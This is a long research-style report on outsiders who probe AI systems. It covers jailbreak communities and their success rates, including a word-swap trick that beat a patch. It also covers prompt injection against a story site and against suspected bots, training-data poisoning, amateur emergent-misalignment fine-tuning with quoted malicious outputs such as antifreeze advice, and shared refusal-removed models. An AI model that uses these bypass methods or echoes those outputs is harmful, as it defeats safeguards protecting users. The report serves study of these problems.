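Shen and colleagues tested five jailbreak prompts from each of the 11 large clusters by combining them with questions on subjects that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at its launch, answered 69% of the time on average with a jailbreak and 41% without one, a difference of 28 percentage points. The rate without a jailbreak was high because the questions included requests for legal opinions and political campaigning, which the model often did not refuse.

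OpenAI's updates made many of these prompts largely ineffective. After a new version of ChatGPT came out in November 2023, 39 of the 55 jailbreaks worked less than 10% of the time. But the fix was easy to get around. When the researchers changed a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts, the success rate rose from 48% to 86%.

Success rates were far lower by 2025. *PrompTrend* (2025), which describes a system for monitoring these communities, reports that jailbreaks from Discord worked 2.8% of the time, those from Reddit 2.1% and those from the code-sharing site GitHub 1.3%. Safeguards had probably improved, but comparing the two studies does not reveal by how much, because they used different models and Shen and colleagues chose their jailbreaks from the most widespread clusters. In the later study, 42.9% of the jailbreaks first appeared on Discord, so a company that watches only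 public collections will see many of them late.

### Why people attack models

Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. They approached the most active people in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each to suggest others. The group included research scientists, artists, students and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm.

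Most of them attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. One described a "trance state" of trial and error in which he would lose an hour or two to something he had not meant to try. Many also worried about what would happen if nobody tested the models openly. One wanted to show people that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not have the technology under control.

When the interviewers asked about outside rewards, many people mentioned attention on social media, and one had written a post that about 100,000 people saw. A few already worked on company red teams, and another hoped to be hired for similar work. Contest prizes have since added a more direct way to earn money.

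*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) reports a later survey of a much broader group, in which about 900 chatbot users answered questions about jailbreaking. Of these, 13.4% had jailbroken a chatbot for entertainment, 14.2% to explore what it could do and 13.2% to get specific information. Men gave each reason more often than women, and the gap was narrowest for getting information (16.3% of men against 8.7% of women).

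The last of those reasons is the survey's closest match to a dislike of censorship, and it was about as common as the other two. Dislike of censorship is much less prominent in the interviews, where Inie and colleagues tagged remarks about censorship but did not group them under motives. Their interviewees were mostly enthusiasts, who may care more about whether they can make a model answer than about the answer.

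People who attack models to do harm are largely missing from the interviews. Inie and colleagues define red teaming as non-malicious, but this partly reflects their method, since they recruited people who shared their attacks openly and excluded secret attacks from the definition. They acknowledge that interviewees were unlikely to confess to a crime. Shen and colleagues call every account that posted a jailbreak "adversarial", and in places "malicious". Neither team could observe what people did with the models' answers, so neither label is good evidence of intent.

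Researchers can study malicious groups by scraping their posts. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) examines how people make sexual images of others without their consent, using 282,154 comments from the message board 4chan and 78,308 posts and comments from Reddit, all from June to November 2025. Members of these forums share image models and fine-tuned add-ons for depicting particular people. The study covers people who would probably never agree to an interview, though it is not about chatbots. Shen and colleagues note that jailbreaks also turn up in underground services for criminals.

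Some attacks on models are meant to reveal that a social media account is automated. *Ignore All Previous Instructions* (2026) describes how users can reply to a suspected bot with a command that a person would ignore and a language model might obey. The paper treats this as a peaceful way to resist automated accounts. This is closer to prompt injection than to a jailbreak.

Artists and website owners who poison training data usually object to companies using their work without permission. Artists can use Nightshade, a free tool from the University of Chicago that slightly alters an image's pixels so that a model trained on the image learns a false association. Website owners can link to the faulty data from Poison Fountain. The experiment with 250 poisoned documents makes it plausible that a small group could have some effect, but making a whole model less useful may take far more data.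 Companies can filter out suspicious pages before training, and protesters have no easy way to check whether a poisoned page got through. There is evidence that poisoning can work under test conditions, but not that protesters have damaged a leading model.

### Credit, secrecy and off-limits targets

The people Inie and colleagues interviewed were careful about credit. One, who had written a widely read post about jailbreaks, insisted that most of the examples were other people's, with their names still visible. Interviewees borrowed each other's prompts, changed them and posted the results, and one compared the process to improvised theatre. Between them, they had received only one complaint for publicising jailbreaks.

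Professionals also borrowed from these communities. A member of one company's red team said the team had first used academic methods for attacking AI systems. For the next systems, it started over and did what Twitter users had been doing for months.

Shen and colleagues found that members of some Discord groups explicitly asked others not to post their jailbreaks on public platforms, to avoid detection. One cluster of prompts took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Posting a jailbreak immediately brings attention but also helps the company fix the flaw, while keeping it secret gives the group longer to use it.

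The interviewees gave no agreed list of forbidden targets. Several had tried to get a model to explain how to make an illegal drug or to suggest crimes, and saw this as a harmless challenge. They objected more to attacks that affected other people. One said that if a private chatbot is rude and only the person who provoked it sees the result, "who cares, right?", but that tricking a public bot into abusing strangers is wrong.

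The same man had noticed that a website for generating children's stories was vulnerable to prompt injection. He did not attack it himself, but he explained the flaw to the person who had shown him the site. That person then attacked it, and the site began to produce pictures of beheadings.

Interviewees also disagreed about which failures matter. Some thought offensive language was mainly a commercial problem, while others worried about bias, misinformation or automated hacking. Dolan's interview with Inie, *LLM red teamers* (2025), quotes a participant who called the argument over "murder bots" and "racist bots" silly, because nobody knew how to solve either problem. Inie told Dolan that the wording of particular attacks goes out of date but the general strategies had held up well.

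### Forum closures and bans

PiunikaWeb (2025) reports that Reddit closed r/ChatGPTJailbreak, which had more than 229,000 users, in December 2025. It also reports that X was changing its rules at the same time to make jailbreaking a punishable offence.

Reddit's reason for closing r/ChatGPTJailbreak is uncertain. RoboRhythms' *r/ChatGPTJailbreak Banned After Rule 8 Enforcement* attributes the closure to the rule against breaking Reddit or interfering with its normal use, but that rule is an odd fit for prompts aimed at other companies' chatbots. The blog is a weak source for Reddit's reasoning, but it illustrates the resentment that such closures cause, calling the ban a "power move" meant to discourage resistance.

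AI companies can suspend the accounts of people who jailbreak their models, but others can still copy a jailbreak that is already public. Closing a forum makes jailbreaks harder for newcomers to find. It also takes a resource away from defenders, since Inie and colleagues report that model developers used the public collections. If the forum's members move to private Discord servers, companies and researchers will see less of what those members find.

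### The cost to the people who do it

Red teamers may spend hours drawing out the worst material a model can produce. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) compares the work to content moderation and warns that prolonged exposure may lead to lasting psychological symptoms and substance abuse. Unlike moderators, red teamers also have to invent the harmful scenarios. However, the paper found little empirical research on red teaming itself, so its warning is based mainly on studies of other jobs.

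*Organization Matters* (2025) reports interviews with people who test generative AI for organisations. They consistently said that their employers did not acknowledge the psychological toll of the work, and most companies offered no formal support. One tester felt guilty about adding to colleagues' distress. Another said managers had moved the testing of pornographic material from men to women because they thought it could damage the men's health. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) argues that companies should treat testers' mental health as a workplace safety issue.

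Much less is known about hobbyists. They can choose their targets and stop when they like, which should give them some protection, but they have no employer to provide counselling or limit their hours. Even mild testing can expose them to harmful responses. One person Inie and colleagues interviewed told a counselling model about some ordinary problems of his own, and it suggested that he kill himself.

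Some testers feel uneasy about what they are doing to the model. *Why White-Box Redteaming Makes Me Feel Weird*, an essay by an entrant in a 2023 contest, is about attacks that use access to a model's inner workings to force its output. It compares them to a villain taking over a victim's body while the victim remains fully conscious.

### The "AI torture chamber"

In September 2026, one person's hobby project on GitHub for running "torture" experiments on locally hosted language models set off a public quarrel, as Koebler (2026) reported for 404 Media on 30 September in *Someone ‘Torturing’ LLMs in a Robot Prison Has Triggered the Dumbest Debate*. People who believed that the models were suffering urged others to report the project to GitHub in large numbers. Some reportedly sent its creator death threats, according to Salvaggio (2026) in *What the ‘AI Torture Chamber’ Debate Got Wrong About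 the Research*.

The project borrowed its method from a research paper, *The Pain Axis*. As Salvaggio explains, the researchers recorded models' internal activity on sentences about painful situations, then subtracted the activity on sentences about related things such as anger, bad news and bodily sensations that do not hurt. When they added the difference to a model's internal activity as it wrote, the model produced language about worthlessness, failure and hurt. This is not a jailbreak, since nobody is trying to get a forbidden answer. The project used small open models, so no AI company could stop it by closing an account.

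The models' statements of distress are poor evidence that they suffer. The researchers built the signal from descriptions of pain, so a model that receives it will tend to write about distress whether or not it feels anything. The researchers say they have not shown that the model consciously experiences distress. Salvaggio compares the result to a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic amplified a similar signal for the Golden Gate Bridge and Claude began to answer as if it were the bridge.

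Some critics objected on other grounds. Cameron Berg, one of the paper's authors, called the project "gratuitously cruel" and "corrupting". *‘Torturing’ LLMs Is Not Real* (Hawking, 2026) argues that models cannot feel pain because they are not conscious, but that tormenting them still reflects badly on the person who does it. Koebler also rejects the idea that the models are conscious and regards the dispute as absurd. The project has raised the question of how hobbyists should treat models but has not produced an agreed norm. Berg's charge that it is corrupting could hold even if models are not conscious, but it depends on whether acting out cruelty on a machine changes how a person behaves elsewhere, which experiments on models cannot answer.

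## Amateur fine-tuning experiments on misalignment

Some outsiders retrain models to behave badly so they can study why models do so. Most of this work concerns emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects too. In early 2025, one such training run on GPT-4o, then the model behind most versions of ChatGPT, cost about $32. The usual test had only eight questions, so students and hobbyists could soon try their own versions of the experiment.

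### The insecure-code experiment

Researchers at Truthful AI, a nonprofit, found the effect by accident while testing whether models can describe their own behaviour, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then rated the security of its own code at 15 out of 100 and its alignment with human values at 40. The alignment score prompted the researchers to ask it about other things.

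When asked for its wish, the model replied that it wanted to kill humans who were dangerous to it. It advised a user who was fed up with their husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze. But it refused to give a recipe for napalm, so the training had not simply removed its refusals.

The researchers measured the effect with eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. They asked each question many times because the same model can give both kind and cruel answers. Another AI model scored the answers for alignment and coherence. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on these questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while the original model almost never did. The researchers had selected the eight questions, so 20% is a poor estimate of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

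Betley, Tan and colleagues also trained control models. One learned from secure code, and another from the same insecure code in examples where users had asked for it, for instance for a security class. Neither became misaligned. A third, trained to accept harmful requests, gave malicious answers to innocent questions much less often than the insecure-code model. In *Emergent Misalignment*, their slides for the 2025 machine-learning conference ICML, they conclude that the training data must implicitly contain malicious intent for misalignment to emerge.

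The security-class control is the most informative because the code was identical and only the reason for writing it changed. The model may have learned what kind of assistant would secretly give a user unsafe code. A referee for Nature, which later published the paper, suggested more simply in the *Peer Review File* that the mention of a class may just be a strong harmless cue that overrides everything else. The control can't distinguish between these explanations.

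The slides also report a test on a base model, which has had no chat or safety training. After fine-tuning on insecure code, it gave misaligned answers 58% of the time when the transcript labelled it as the assistant, compared with 3% after fine-tuning on secure code. When the transcript labelled it as a second user, the rates were 5.6% and 1.6%. Because this model had no safety training, the effect can't come only from undoing such training. It seems to depend heavily on what the model has learned about how AI assistants talk.

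### Who took it up

Two members of the original team invited others to contribute in *Open problems in emergent misalignment* (2025), a post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish informal work. They suggested trying new training data, other models and changes to the test. They also warned that two models trained in the same way can become misaligned to different degrees, because training is partly random. They therefore recommended training at least a couple of models for every set-up, each with a different seed (the number that fixes the random choices).

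megasilverfist, a commenter who was "very new to alignment work", asked whether training on material that is taboo but not immoral would have the same effect, and later tried it with swearing. *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* (megasilverfist, 2025) describes the result.

The other people who ran the best-known informal experiments had varying amounts of support. Bostock (2025) reports working independently on *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* for an afternoon during a holiday, before a research placement at LASR Labs. Pepe and Tipirneni (2025) give Harvard College addresses in *Emergent misalignment on a budget*. Tennant, Timm and colleagues did the project described in *Reproduction, Extension & Mitigations* in the final week of ARENA, a training course for alignment engineers. Anders Woodruff, who tested aesthetic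 preferences, had a mentor during a summer fellowship at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that also employed one of the original paper's authors.

| Experiment | Model | Training data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostock | GPT-4.1-nano | 200 correct answers about excrement | Rare harmful answers, but more than after ordinary answers to the same questions |
| megasilverfist | Llama-3.1-8B | About 2,000 factual answers rewritten with swearing | 10 clearly malicious answers among the 75 that the AI judge rated worst |
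| Woodruff | GPT-4.1 | Statements of liking for unpopular music, buildings and so on | 15.9% of answers misaligned |
| Pepe and Tipirneni | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | The original insecure code, training one layer of the model at a time | A large effect in two of four layers and almost none in the last |
| Tennant and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 2,752 dangerous answers to medical questions | Much more misalignment than from insecure code |

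### What the follow-ups tried

In Woodruff's training data, users asked about matters of taste and the model gave answers that most people would disagree with. The model never harmed or disobeyed anyone in these examples. Training on popular preferences caused much less misalignment, so learning to express opinions was not the whole cause. Woodruff had noticed that misaligned models tend to prefer unpopular things, and the experiment suggests that training a model to prefer unpopular things can also make it misaligned.

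Bostock went further by fine-tuning a model on answers that were correct as well as harmless. For example, the model learned to suggest a stool sample when asked what test a doctor might order. Claude wrote the examples, and a separate copy of Claude checked them and found nothing harmful. The model then occasionally told users to mix household cleaning products, which can produce poisonous gas, or asked for a guide to hacking a government database. Bostock concluded that emergent misalignment "can be triggered by pretty much anything".

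megasilverfist also kept the content harmless, and changed only the style. An AI model rewrote factual answers on topics from Wikipedia with frequent swearing, and two models rejected any rewrite that was hostile or inaccurate. The result resembled a rude person more than a cartoon villain. As ruler of the world, it often proposed far-left policies such as a global minimum wage. It also produced some nasty answers, including a wish to track down a woman who had left the speaker.

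Pepe and Tipirneni studied where in the model fine-tuning causes misalignment. They used LoRA, a low-compute method that leaves the model's own weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers, called an adapter. Adapters on the 21st and 41st of the model's 64 layers caused the most misalignment. They then measured how each adapter shifted the model's internal activity, averaged the shifts into a single direction, and added that direction to the original model. This also made the model misaligned, but only when they amplified the direction 20 to 150 times, and its answers were less coherent than with the adapter. They inferred that no single direction in one layer accounts for the whole effect.

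The medical project tested whether fine-tuning on bad advice in plain English would cause more misalignment than fine-tuning on bad code. It did, and the fine-tuned model also made absurd factual errors, such as saying that Mickey Mouse wrote *Romeo and Juliet*. The team told all its open models that they were uncensored and must do the user's will. The model without fine-tuning got the same instruction, so the comparison is still useful, but the rates of misalignment may not apply to a model that doesn't get it.

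Tennant and colleagues then trained the misaligned models on questions and answers based on optimistic essays about AI, which returned them roughly to their original behaviour. They had expected this because some people think models learn to be bad partly from reading gloomy predictions about AI. A commenter objected that any further training might have the same effect by making the models forget the bad examples. Training another copy on text unrelated to AI would have tested this objection.

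Turner, Soligo and colleagues, a mentored research team, studied plain-English advice more thoroughly. They trained nine models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. According to the original team's replies in the *Peer Review File*, up to 40% of answers were misaligned, with coherence scores above 95%. Quanta Magazine compares that 40% with the original 5.9%, which exaggerates the increase because the 5.9% comes from the larger set of questions. On the eight standard questions, GPT-4o's rate was 20%. Even so, the study gave other researchers small open models in which the effect was easy to see, which none of the quick projects did.

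### One post and its comments

Bostock's post shows how open review works on a forum, because readers can see the objections, the extra experiment and the author's doubts about it in one place.

The first version of the post compared the fine-tuned model only with ordinary GPT-4.1-nano. Owain Evans, who founded Truthful AI and co-wrote the original paper, said that the graph was unclear and that fine-tuning on harmless data can by itself cause 1% to 2% misalignment on these tests. He suggested training another model on the same questions with ordinary answers. Bostock did this with the same settings and added the results to the post. The model trained on answers about excrement still gave more harmful answers than this control.

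Bostock then pointed out a problem with the control. Loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts its training examples, started at about 6 for the answers about excrement and about 3 for the ordinary ones, and fell to about 1 for both. The first model had therefore changed more, which might explain some of the difference. A better control would use inoffensive answers that were just as hard to predict.

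In *Will Non-Dual Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* (2025), another reader happened to supply something close to this. The reader had no experience of machine learning and spent a couple of hours on the experiment, reusing Bostock's published code. They rewrote the answers in the language of non-dualism, the teaching that the self and the world are one, so that farm manure became "consciousness fertilizing itself as earth". Loss started even higher, at about 7, but the model gave fewer harmful answers. This is some evidence that a large change is not enough to cause misalignment.

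The newcomer concluded that non-dual language reduces misalignment. A commenter countered that the model had mostly learned to talk like a mystic and might have learned little about excrement. This is a good objection to the claimed remedy, but the model remains just as useful as a control for the size of the change.

Readers of Bostock's post also argued about the cause. One suggested that training on almost any data with little safety content could erode a model's safety training. Another proposed nearly the reverse, that models have learned from many chatbot transcripts that assistants don't normally talk about excrement, so a model trained to give such answers infers that it is playing a wicked version of an assistant. The second commenter found it worrying that opposite premises had led to the same prediction. The original team also found the effect in a base model, which had no safety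 training to erode, and this favours the second explanation.

A member of the original team pointed out that secure code and popular tastes do not cause misalignment, so something more specific about the data must matter. This contradicts Bostock's claim that training on "pretty much anything" can cause it. The experiment supports a narrower finding, that training one small model on correct answers about excrement made it give harmful replies more often than training it on ordinary answers did. Another commenter asked whether the effect was very small, since the average harmfulness score had barely changed. The post's discussion section still contains the broad claim, so readers who skip the comments will miss the correction.

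Nature's referees also asked for controls. One wanted a model trained on safe code full of words such as "exploit" and "kill", in case the vocabulary was causing the misalignment. The team declined, saying it had already filtered out such words and that the security-class control used identical code. The referee raised many other objections and still had substantial reservations after the revision. Formal review was more systematic because the team had to answer every point. A forum author can ignore any comment, but an interested one can run the missing experiment straight away, as Bostock did.

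### Judges that mistake rudeness for malice

Nearly all these experiments rely on an AI judge to score answers, and megasilverfist found that the usual judge gave lower scores to answers that contained swearing. It gave a profane but harmless description of the Svalbard seed vault 10 out of 100 for alignment. Changing the judge and telling it to ignore tone reduced the bias but did not remove it.

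megasilverfist therefore read the 75 answers with the worst scores, and relatives checked ten of the verdicts. Ten answers were clearly malicious and two were merely selfish, which means that the judge had been wrong about most of the worst-looking answers. The effect was smaller than the scores implied, but it did not disappear, since the control model produced no malicious answers at all.

Pepe and Tipirneni had a different problem with GPT-4o as a judge. The model gave very low alignment scores to some answers that were too incoherent to be either aligned or misaligned. They confirmed by hand that some of the low-scoring answers were really malicious.

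The original team told Nature's referees that its judge could distinguish a model instructed to be evil from one instructed to be helpful, and that the scores broadly agreed with the team's own reading of the answers. But these are easy cases, and a judge that handles them may still misjudge a crude but well-meant answer, the kind that experiments with odd training data will produce.

### Small samples and failed replications

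Someone fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on the insecure-code data, asked it each question five times, and found no misalignment. A commenter on *Open problems in emergent misalignment* replied that five answers might be too few, since even the original Qwen model gave misaligned answers only about 5% of the time. At that rate, all five answers to a question would look normal 77% of the time. Bostock's 200 answers per question were much better, but a sample of that size still has about a 37% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs, on average, once in 200 answers.

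Sampling more answers from one model doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. Tennant and colleagues repeated the original GPT-4o experiment and found about 6% misalignment on the same eight questions, compared with 20% in the original. They took 30 answers to each question, 240 in all, so chance variation among the answers is unlikely to explain the gap. But they trained only one model, whereas the original team trained ten, and they used a different judge.

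Some models may resist the effect. The original team briefly tried Llama-3.3-70B and found no emergent misalignment. Another commenter got one alarming answer from it, in which the model proposed worldwide surveillance and starting wars. Posted alone, that answer could have passed for a successful replication, but the commenter asked the same question 1,000 more times and never got another like it.

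*Replication of Betley et al. (2025)*, a 2026 post by an independent blogger, describes a more careful replication attempt that failed. The blogger trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on the original data and collected 25 answers to each of 85 questions. The judge rated 18% of the answers as misaligned after training on insecure code, 12% after training on secure code and 3% with no fine-tuning. But both fine-tuned models answered in code more than half the time, even when the question had nothing to do with programming, and the judge penalised security flaws in that code. When the blogger removed the code answers, most of the gap between secure and insecure training disappeared.

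The original team used LoRA for all its open models, and Pepe and Tipirneni reproduced the effect in the same Qwen model with LoRA on a single layer. This rules out the blogger's suggestion that the effect may need full fine-tuning. The blogger also suggests, more plausibly, that the replication may have changed what the model learned by storing its weights at lower precision than the original had, which was done to save memory. Testing this would take one more run at full precision. *Chasing Emergent Misalignment, Part 2* instead covers models that resist the effect, faults in chat templates, and early detection.

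*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* used GPT-4o with the original settings. The model's first answer to the question about ruling the world was a promise to make kindness mandatory. One kind answer is unsurprising from a model that gives malicious answers 20% of the time. The claim in the title matters more, because a model that had only lost its filters would be much less worrying than one that had turned malicious. However, the original team had tested a control model that accepted harmful requests. It was unfiltered in this sense, but it gave far fewer malicious answers to innocent questions.

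### What counts as broad

People also disagree about how far bad behaviour must spread before it counts as emergent misalignment. Insecure code and advice to poison a husband have almost nothing in common except that both are harmful. Bad medical advice and bad relationship advice are much closer, since both are answers in English to somebody who wants help. The high rates in the medical, financial and sports experiments may therefore partly reflect how similar the bad answers were to the training data. But recommending the wrong treatment is still very different from calling for AI to rule the world.

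Nature's second referee thought the word "emergent" was hype and proposed "narrow-to-wide misalignment" instead. The referee also argued that the result was unsurprising, since earlier work had found a single direction in models' internal activity that controls refusal. The team replied that its models were malicious, not just compliant, which is a real difference. But it also wrote that measuring the effect exactly was "not that important", because the rate varies with the model and the questions.

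This is reasonable for showing that the effect exists, since one well-checked case is enough, but less so for comparing training data, which most of the informal experiments try to do. As in the contests, an overall rate can hide failures concentrated in a few questions, so megasilverfist's misaligned model and the original team's could get the same score while behaving quite differently.

### Which findings lasted

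The original team's ICML slides list two blog posts beside four papers under the heading "great follow up work". One post is Pepe and Tipirneni's, and the other is *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too*, by Jacob Dunefsky, who optimised a steering vector on a single example and found that it caused misalignment. Dunefsky also presented the method at an ICML workshop, in a paper with Arman Cohan, so the post was a researcher's informal work, not a hobbyist's project. The original team later cited the post in its reply to Nature's referees, one of whom complained that much of the follow-up work had not been peer reviewed.

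Pepe and Tipirneni's main result has held up, and Turner and colleagues went further by producing misalignment with the smallest possible adapter. The doubts about a single direction are harder to settle. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) moved one direction from a misaligned Qwen model into another that shared only its initial training, and about 2.8% of the second model's answers became misaligned. This shows that one direction can cause some broad misalignment, but the rate is low enough that there may also be other causes. They also found that whether fine-tuning uses this direction depends on the training method, which could explain some of the disagreement between small experiments.

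Several larger studies confirmed that bad medical advice causes emergent misalignment. Tennant and colleagues cite one of them, from OpenAI, so their project was useful corroboration rather than the first report. OpenAI also found that further fine-tuning can reverse the effect, which supports the project's practical result but not its theory that optimism about AI caused the reversal.

A commenter on *Open problems in emergent misalignment* predicted that a small adapter would push a model towards general badness, because it has too little capacity to learn only the narrow task, and planned to shrink the adapter as far as possible. Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, tested a similar idea at the research organisation FAR.AI, with 18 adapter sizes and three seeds for each. Misalignment peaked at intermediate sizes, so the simple version of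 the prediction was wrong. Turner and colleagues also got the effect by retraining all of a model's weights, so limited adapter capacity can't be the whole cause.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, a 2026 conference paper by Soligo, Turner and colleagues, gives stronger support for a version of the same intuition. It finds that models can learn the narrow task alone, but that becoming generally bad is a more stable and efficient way to fit the training data.

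Later, megasilverfist reported evidence for at least two separate directions of misalignment, which would fit the difference between the swearing model and the others, and promised a full write-up. A commenter asked whether the directions were separate or just points on a continuum, and the claim is still unsettled. If there are several directions, a defence that works against one kind of misalignment may miss another.

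The informal experiments have been most useful for finding out which kinds of data cause the effect. Professional researchers might not have thought to train a model on text about excrement, as Bostock did, and would have found it hard to justify a grant for it. One commenter compared Bostock's post to a satirical chemistry paper in which adding bird droppings improved a material. Once something so silly has produced the effect, another paper that only shows it with new data is less interesting, and researchers can move on to explaining it. The experiments have been much less useful for measuring how often the effect occurs, because most lacked the controls, human checks and repeated runs with different random seeds that a reliable estimate requires.

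### When AI agents run the experiments

In August 2025, Claude wrote and checked Bostock's training data and wrote nearly all the code, and another model judged the answers. Bostock chose the question, and Evans suggested the control. An AI agent can now do such an experiment from start to finish, so there are few good reasons to use only one seed. At 2025 prices, ten GPT-4o runs for each of three kinds of data would have cost about $960, and small open models are far cheaper.

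*Emergent Misalignment Needs a Reproducible Judge* (2026), by someone who led a student group on these experiments, proposes a standard procedure in which anyone can train a small model on their own dataset and run a fixed test. An automated system could then search through many candidate datasets. This would be much better than comparing posts that each used a different judge.

Automated search would also produce more false alarms. If a test wrongly flags 5% of harmless data sets, a search through 100 of them will turn up about five that look dangerous. An agent that looks for the highest score may also learn to exploit the judge, which gives high scores to swearing and to answers in code. Repeating each apparent success with new seeds would remove many of the chance results but not the judge's mistakes, since the same judge would make them again. megasilverfist found those mistakes by reading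 the answers, so somebody still needs to read a sample.

Cheap experiments should help most with replication, which earns people little recognition when they do it by hand. *Rerunning AI safety papers on every frontier release* describes a fellowship in the summer of 2026 that repeated earlier safety experiments, often on newer models. Testing newer models matters for emergent misalignment because the effect seems to grow with capability. The *Peer Review File* reports that GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers 48% of the time, more than twice the rate for GPT-4o. Results from the small models that hobbyists can afford may therefore underestimate the problem in larger ones.

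## Shared open models with their refusals removed

Refusal removal changes an open-weight model so that it no longer declines harmful requests. People often upload the altered models to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, and tend to advertise the change with labels such as "uncensored" or "abliterated". The second label comes from abliteration, a common method of removing refusals.

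An altered model, unlike a jailbroken one, answers plainly worded requests in any conversation, and so does every copy of it. The original maker can't patch or recall those copies. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem by comparing two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The company could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, because it does not control the copies.

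### How many there are

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) made the first large count of shared models with their refusals removed. Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored", "unfiltered" and "jailbreak" in models' names, tags and descriptions. By 9 September 2025 the search had found 8,608 repositories (pages of files that usually hold one model each) from 1,303 accounts. They made up about 0.4% of the more than 2 million models on the site.

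Uploads accelerated most in the second half of 2024 and often jumped after a company released a major open model. Growth slowed shortly before the count ended, which Sokhansanj links to a shortage of notable new models to alter.

People had downloaded the altered models 43.1 million times, not much more than the 38.4 million downloads of one popular ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Models from five accounts made up 60.6% of the downloads, and models from 20 accounts made up 85.8%. The paper's abstract attributes the 60% to the top 5% of accounts, which would be about 65 accounts, but the detailed results show it was five.

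The number of these models rose steeply again over the following months. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. *The guardrails problem just played out on both sides*, by the security company ThreatDown, reports 75 new models without guardrails in July 2025 and 822 in April 2026.

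An automated tool explains much of this growth. Before its release in November 2025, removing refusals took some knowledge of the inner workings of language models. The AI security company 10a Labs found in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) that uploaders published about 89 newly altered models a month before the tool's release and about 338 a month after it. The number of accounts that had published at least one rose from about 640 to at least 1,055. But the tool produced only about 54% of the new models in early 2026. The other 46% would come to about 155 a month, well above the earlier 89, so something else must have contributed too.

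### What the counts include and miss

Published counts of altered models are hard to reconcile, mainly because the sources counted different things. NPR's figure for May 2026 is lower than Sokhansanj's for the previous September, although the number of altered models had grown. The later figures are also hard to compare. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, gives more than 6,500 for July 2026, and Guézennec (2026), in *IA sans censure (abliterated)*, found 8,159 in September.

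| Source | Date | Number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 | Text models that matched a list of search terms, including "roleplay" |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 12,360 | Altered models, compressed copies, merged models and harmful datasets |
| NPR | May 2026 | Over 6,000 | Abliterated models only |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Over 6,500 | Models with any of three tags, including "abliterated" and "uncensored" |
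| Guézennec | September 2026 | 8,159 | Models that carry the word "abliterated" |

Most of these repositories are probably copies. Of the 12,360 that 10a Labs counted, 3,471 were original altered models and 8,164 were compressed versions, which need less memory and can run on ordinary computers. Other people made about 1,800 compressed copies of one account's 192 originals. The number of repositories is therefore a better measure of how easy altered models are to get than of how many different ones exist.

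Keyword searches also pick up models that nobody has altered in this way. 10a Labs used GPT-5 to sort 17,727 search results and rejected 30% of them as false matches, but nobody checked GPT-5's accuracy by hand. Sokhansanj's search included the term "roleplay", so it may have caught models made for interactive fiction that never had their refusals removed.

The same searches miss altered models with innocent names. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, looked for these by their training data. One model's description did not mention safeguards but listed a training dataset known to contain harmful content. 10a Labs reports that the team identified about 11,000 uncensored models. That total includes models whose status the team inferred, so it may also contain false matches.

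Download counts are a poor measure of use, because Hugging Face counts downloads per repository, not per person. Someone who rents cloud machines may download a model again for each new machine, while someone else may download it once and use it for years or pass it on. Still, interest has probably grown a great deal, since ThreatDown reports 22 million downloads in 30 days, about half of Sokhansanj's all-time total.

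Sokhansanj's breakdown of the downloads is also doubtful. It attributes only 10.1% of downloads to compressed models, yet the busiest account alone had 21.5%, and 10a Labs lists that account as the largest publisher of compressed copies. The counts are good evidence that altered models are plentiful and that a few accounts supply most of them, but they can't show how many people run the models or why.

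### How often altered models still refuse

A label doesn't prove that a model has lost its refusals, so Sokhansanj also tested 20 altered models and five ordinary ones on 50 unsafe prompts. These included requests for election disinformation and help with fraud, nearly all in plain language. The altered models answered an average of 80.0% of the prompts, compared with 19.2% for the ordinary ones. GPT-5 was used to judge the answers, and its verdicts matched Sokhansanj's own on 99.7% of a sample of 300.

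The gap was narrowest for prompts about bias and widest for harmful instructions, such as those for fraud, where compliance rose from almost zero to more than 75%. Some smaller models complied as often as far larger ones, so people can get similar compliance on an ordinary computer.

One model from the Chinese company DeepSeek raises the 19.2% baseline considerably. It answered 39% of the prompts even though nobody had removed its refusals, while the other four models averaged about 14%. Some prompts concerned subjects that Chinese law restricts, such as social stability, and ordinary models answered these fairly often, so part of the baseline reflects disagreement about what counts as unsafe.

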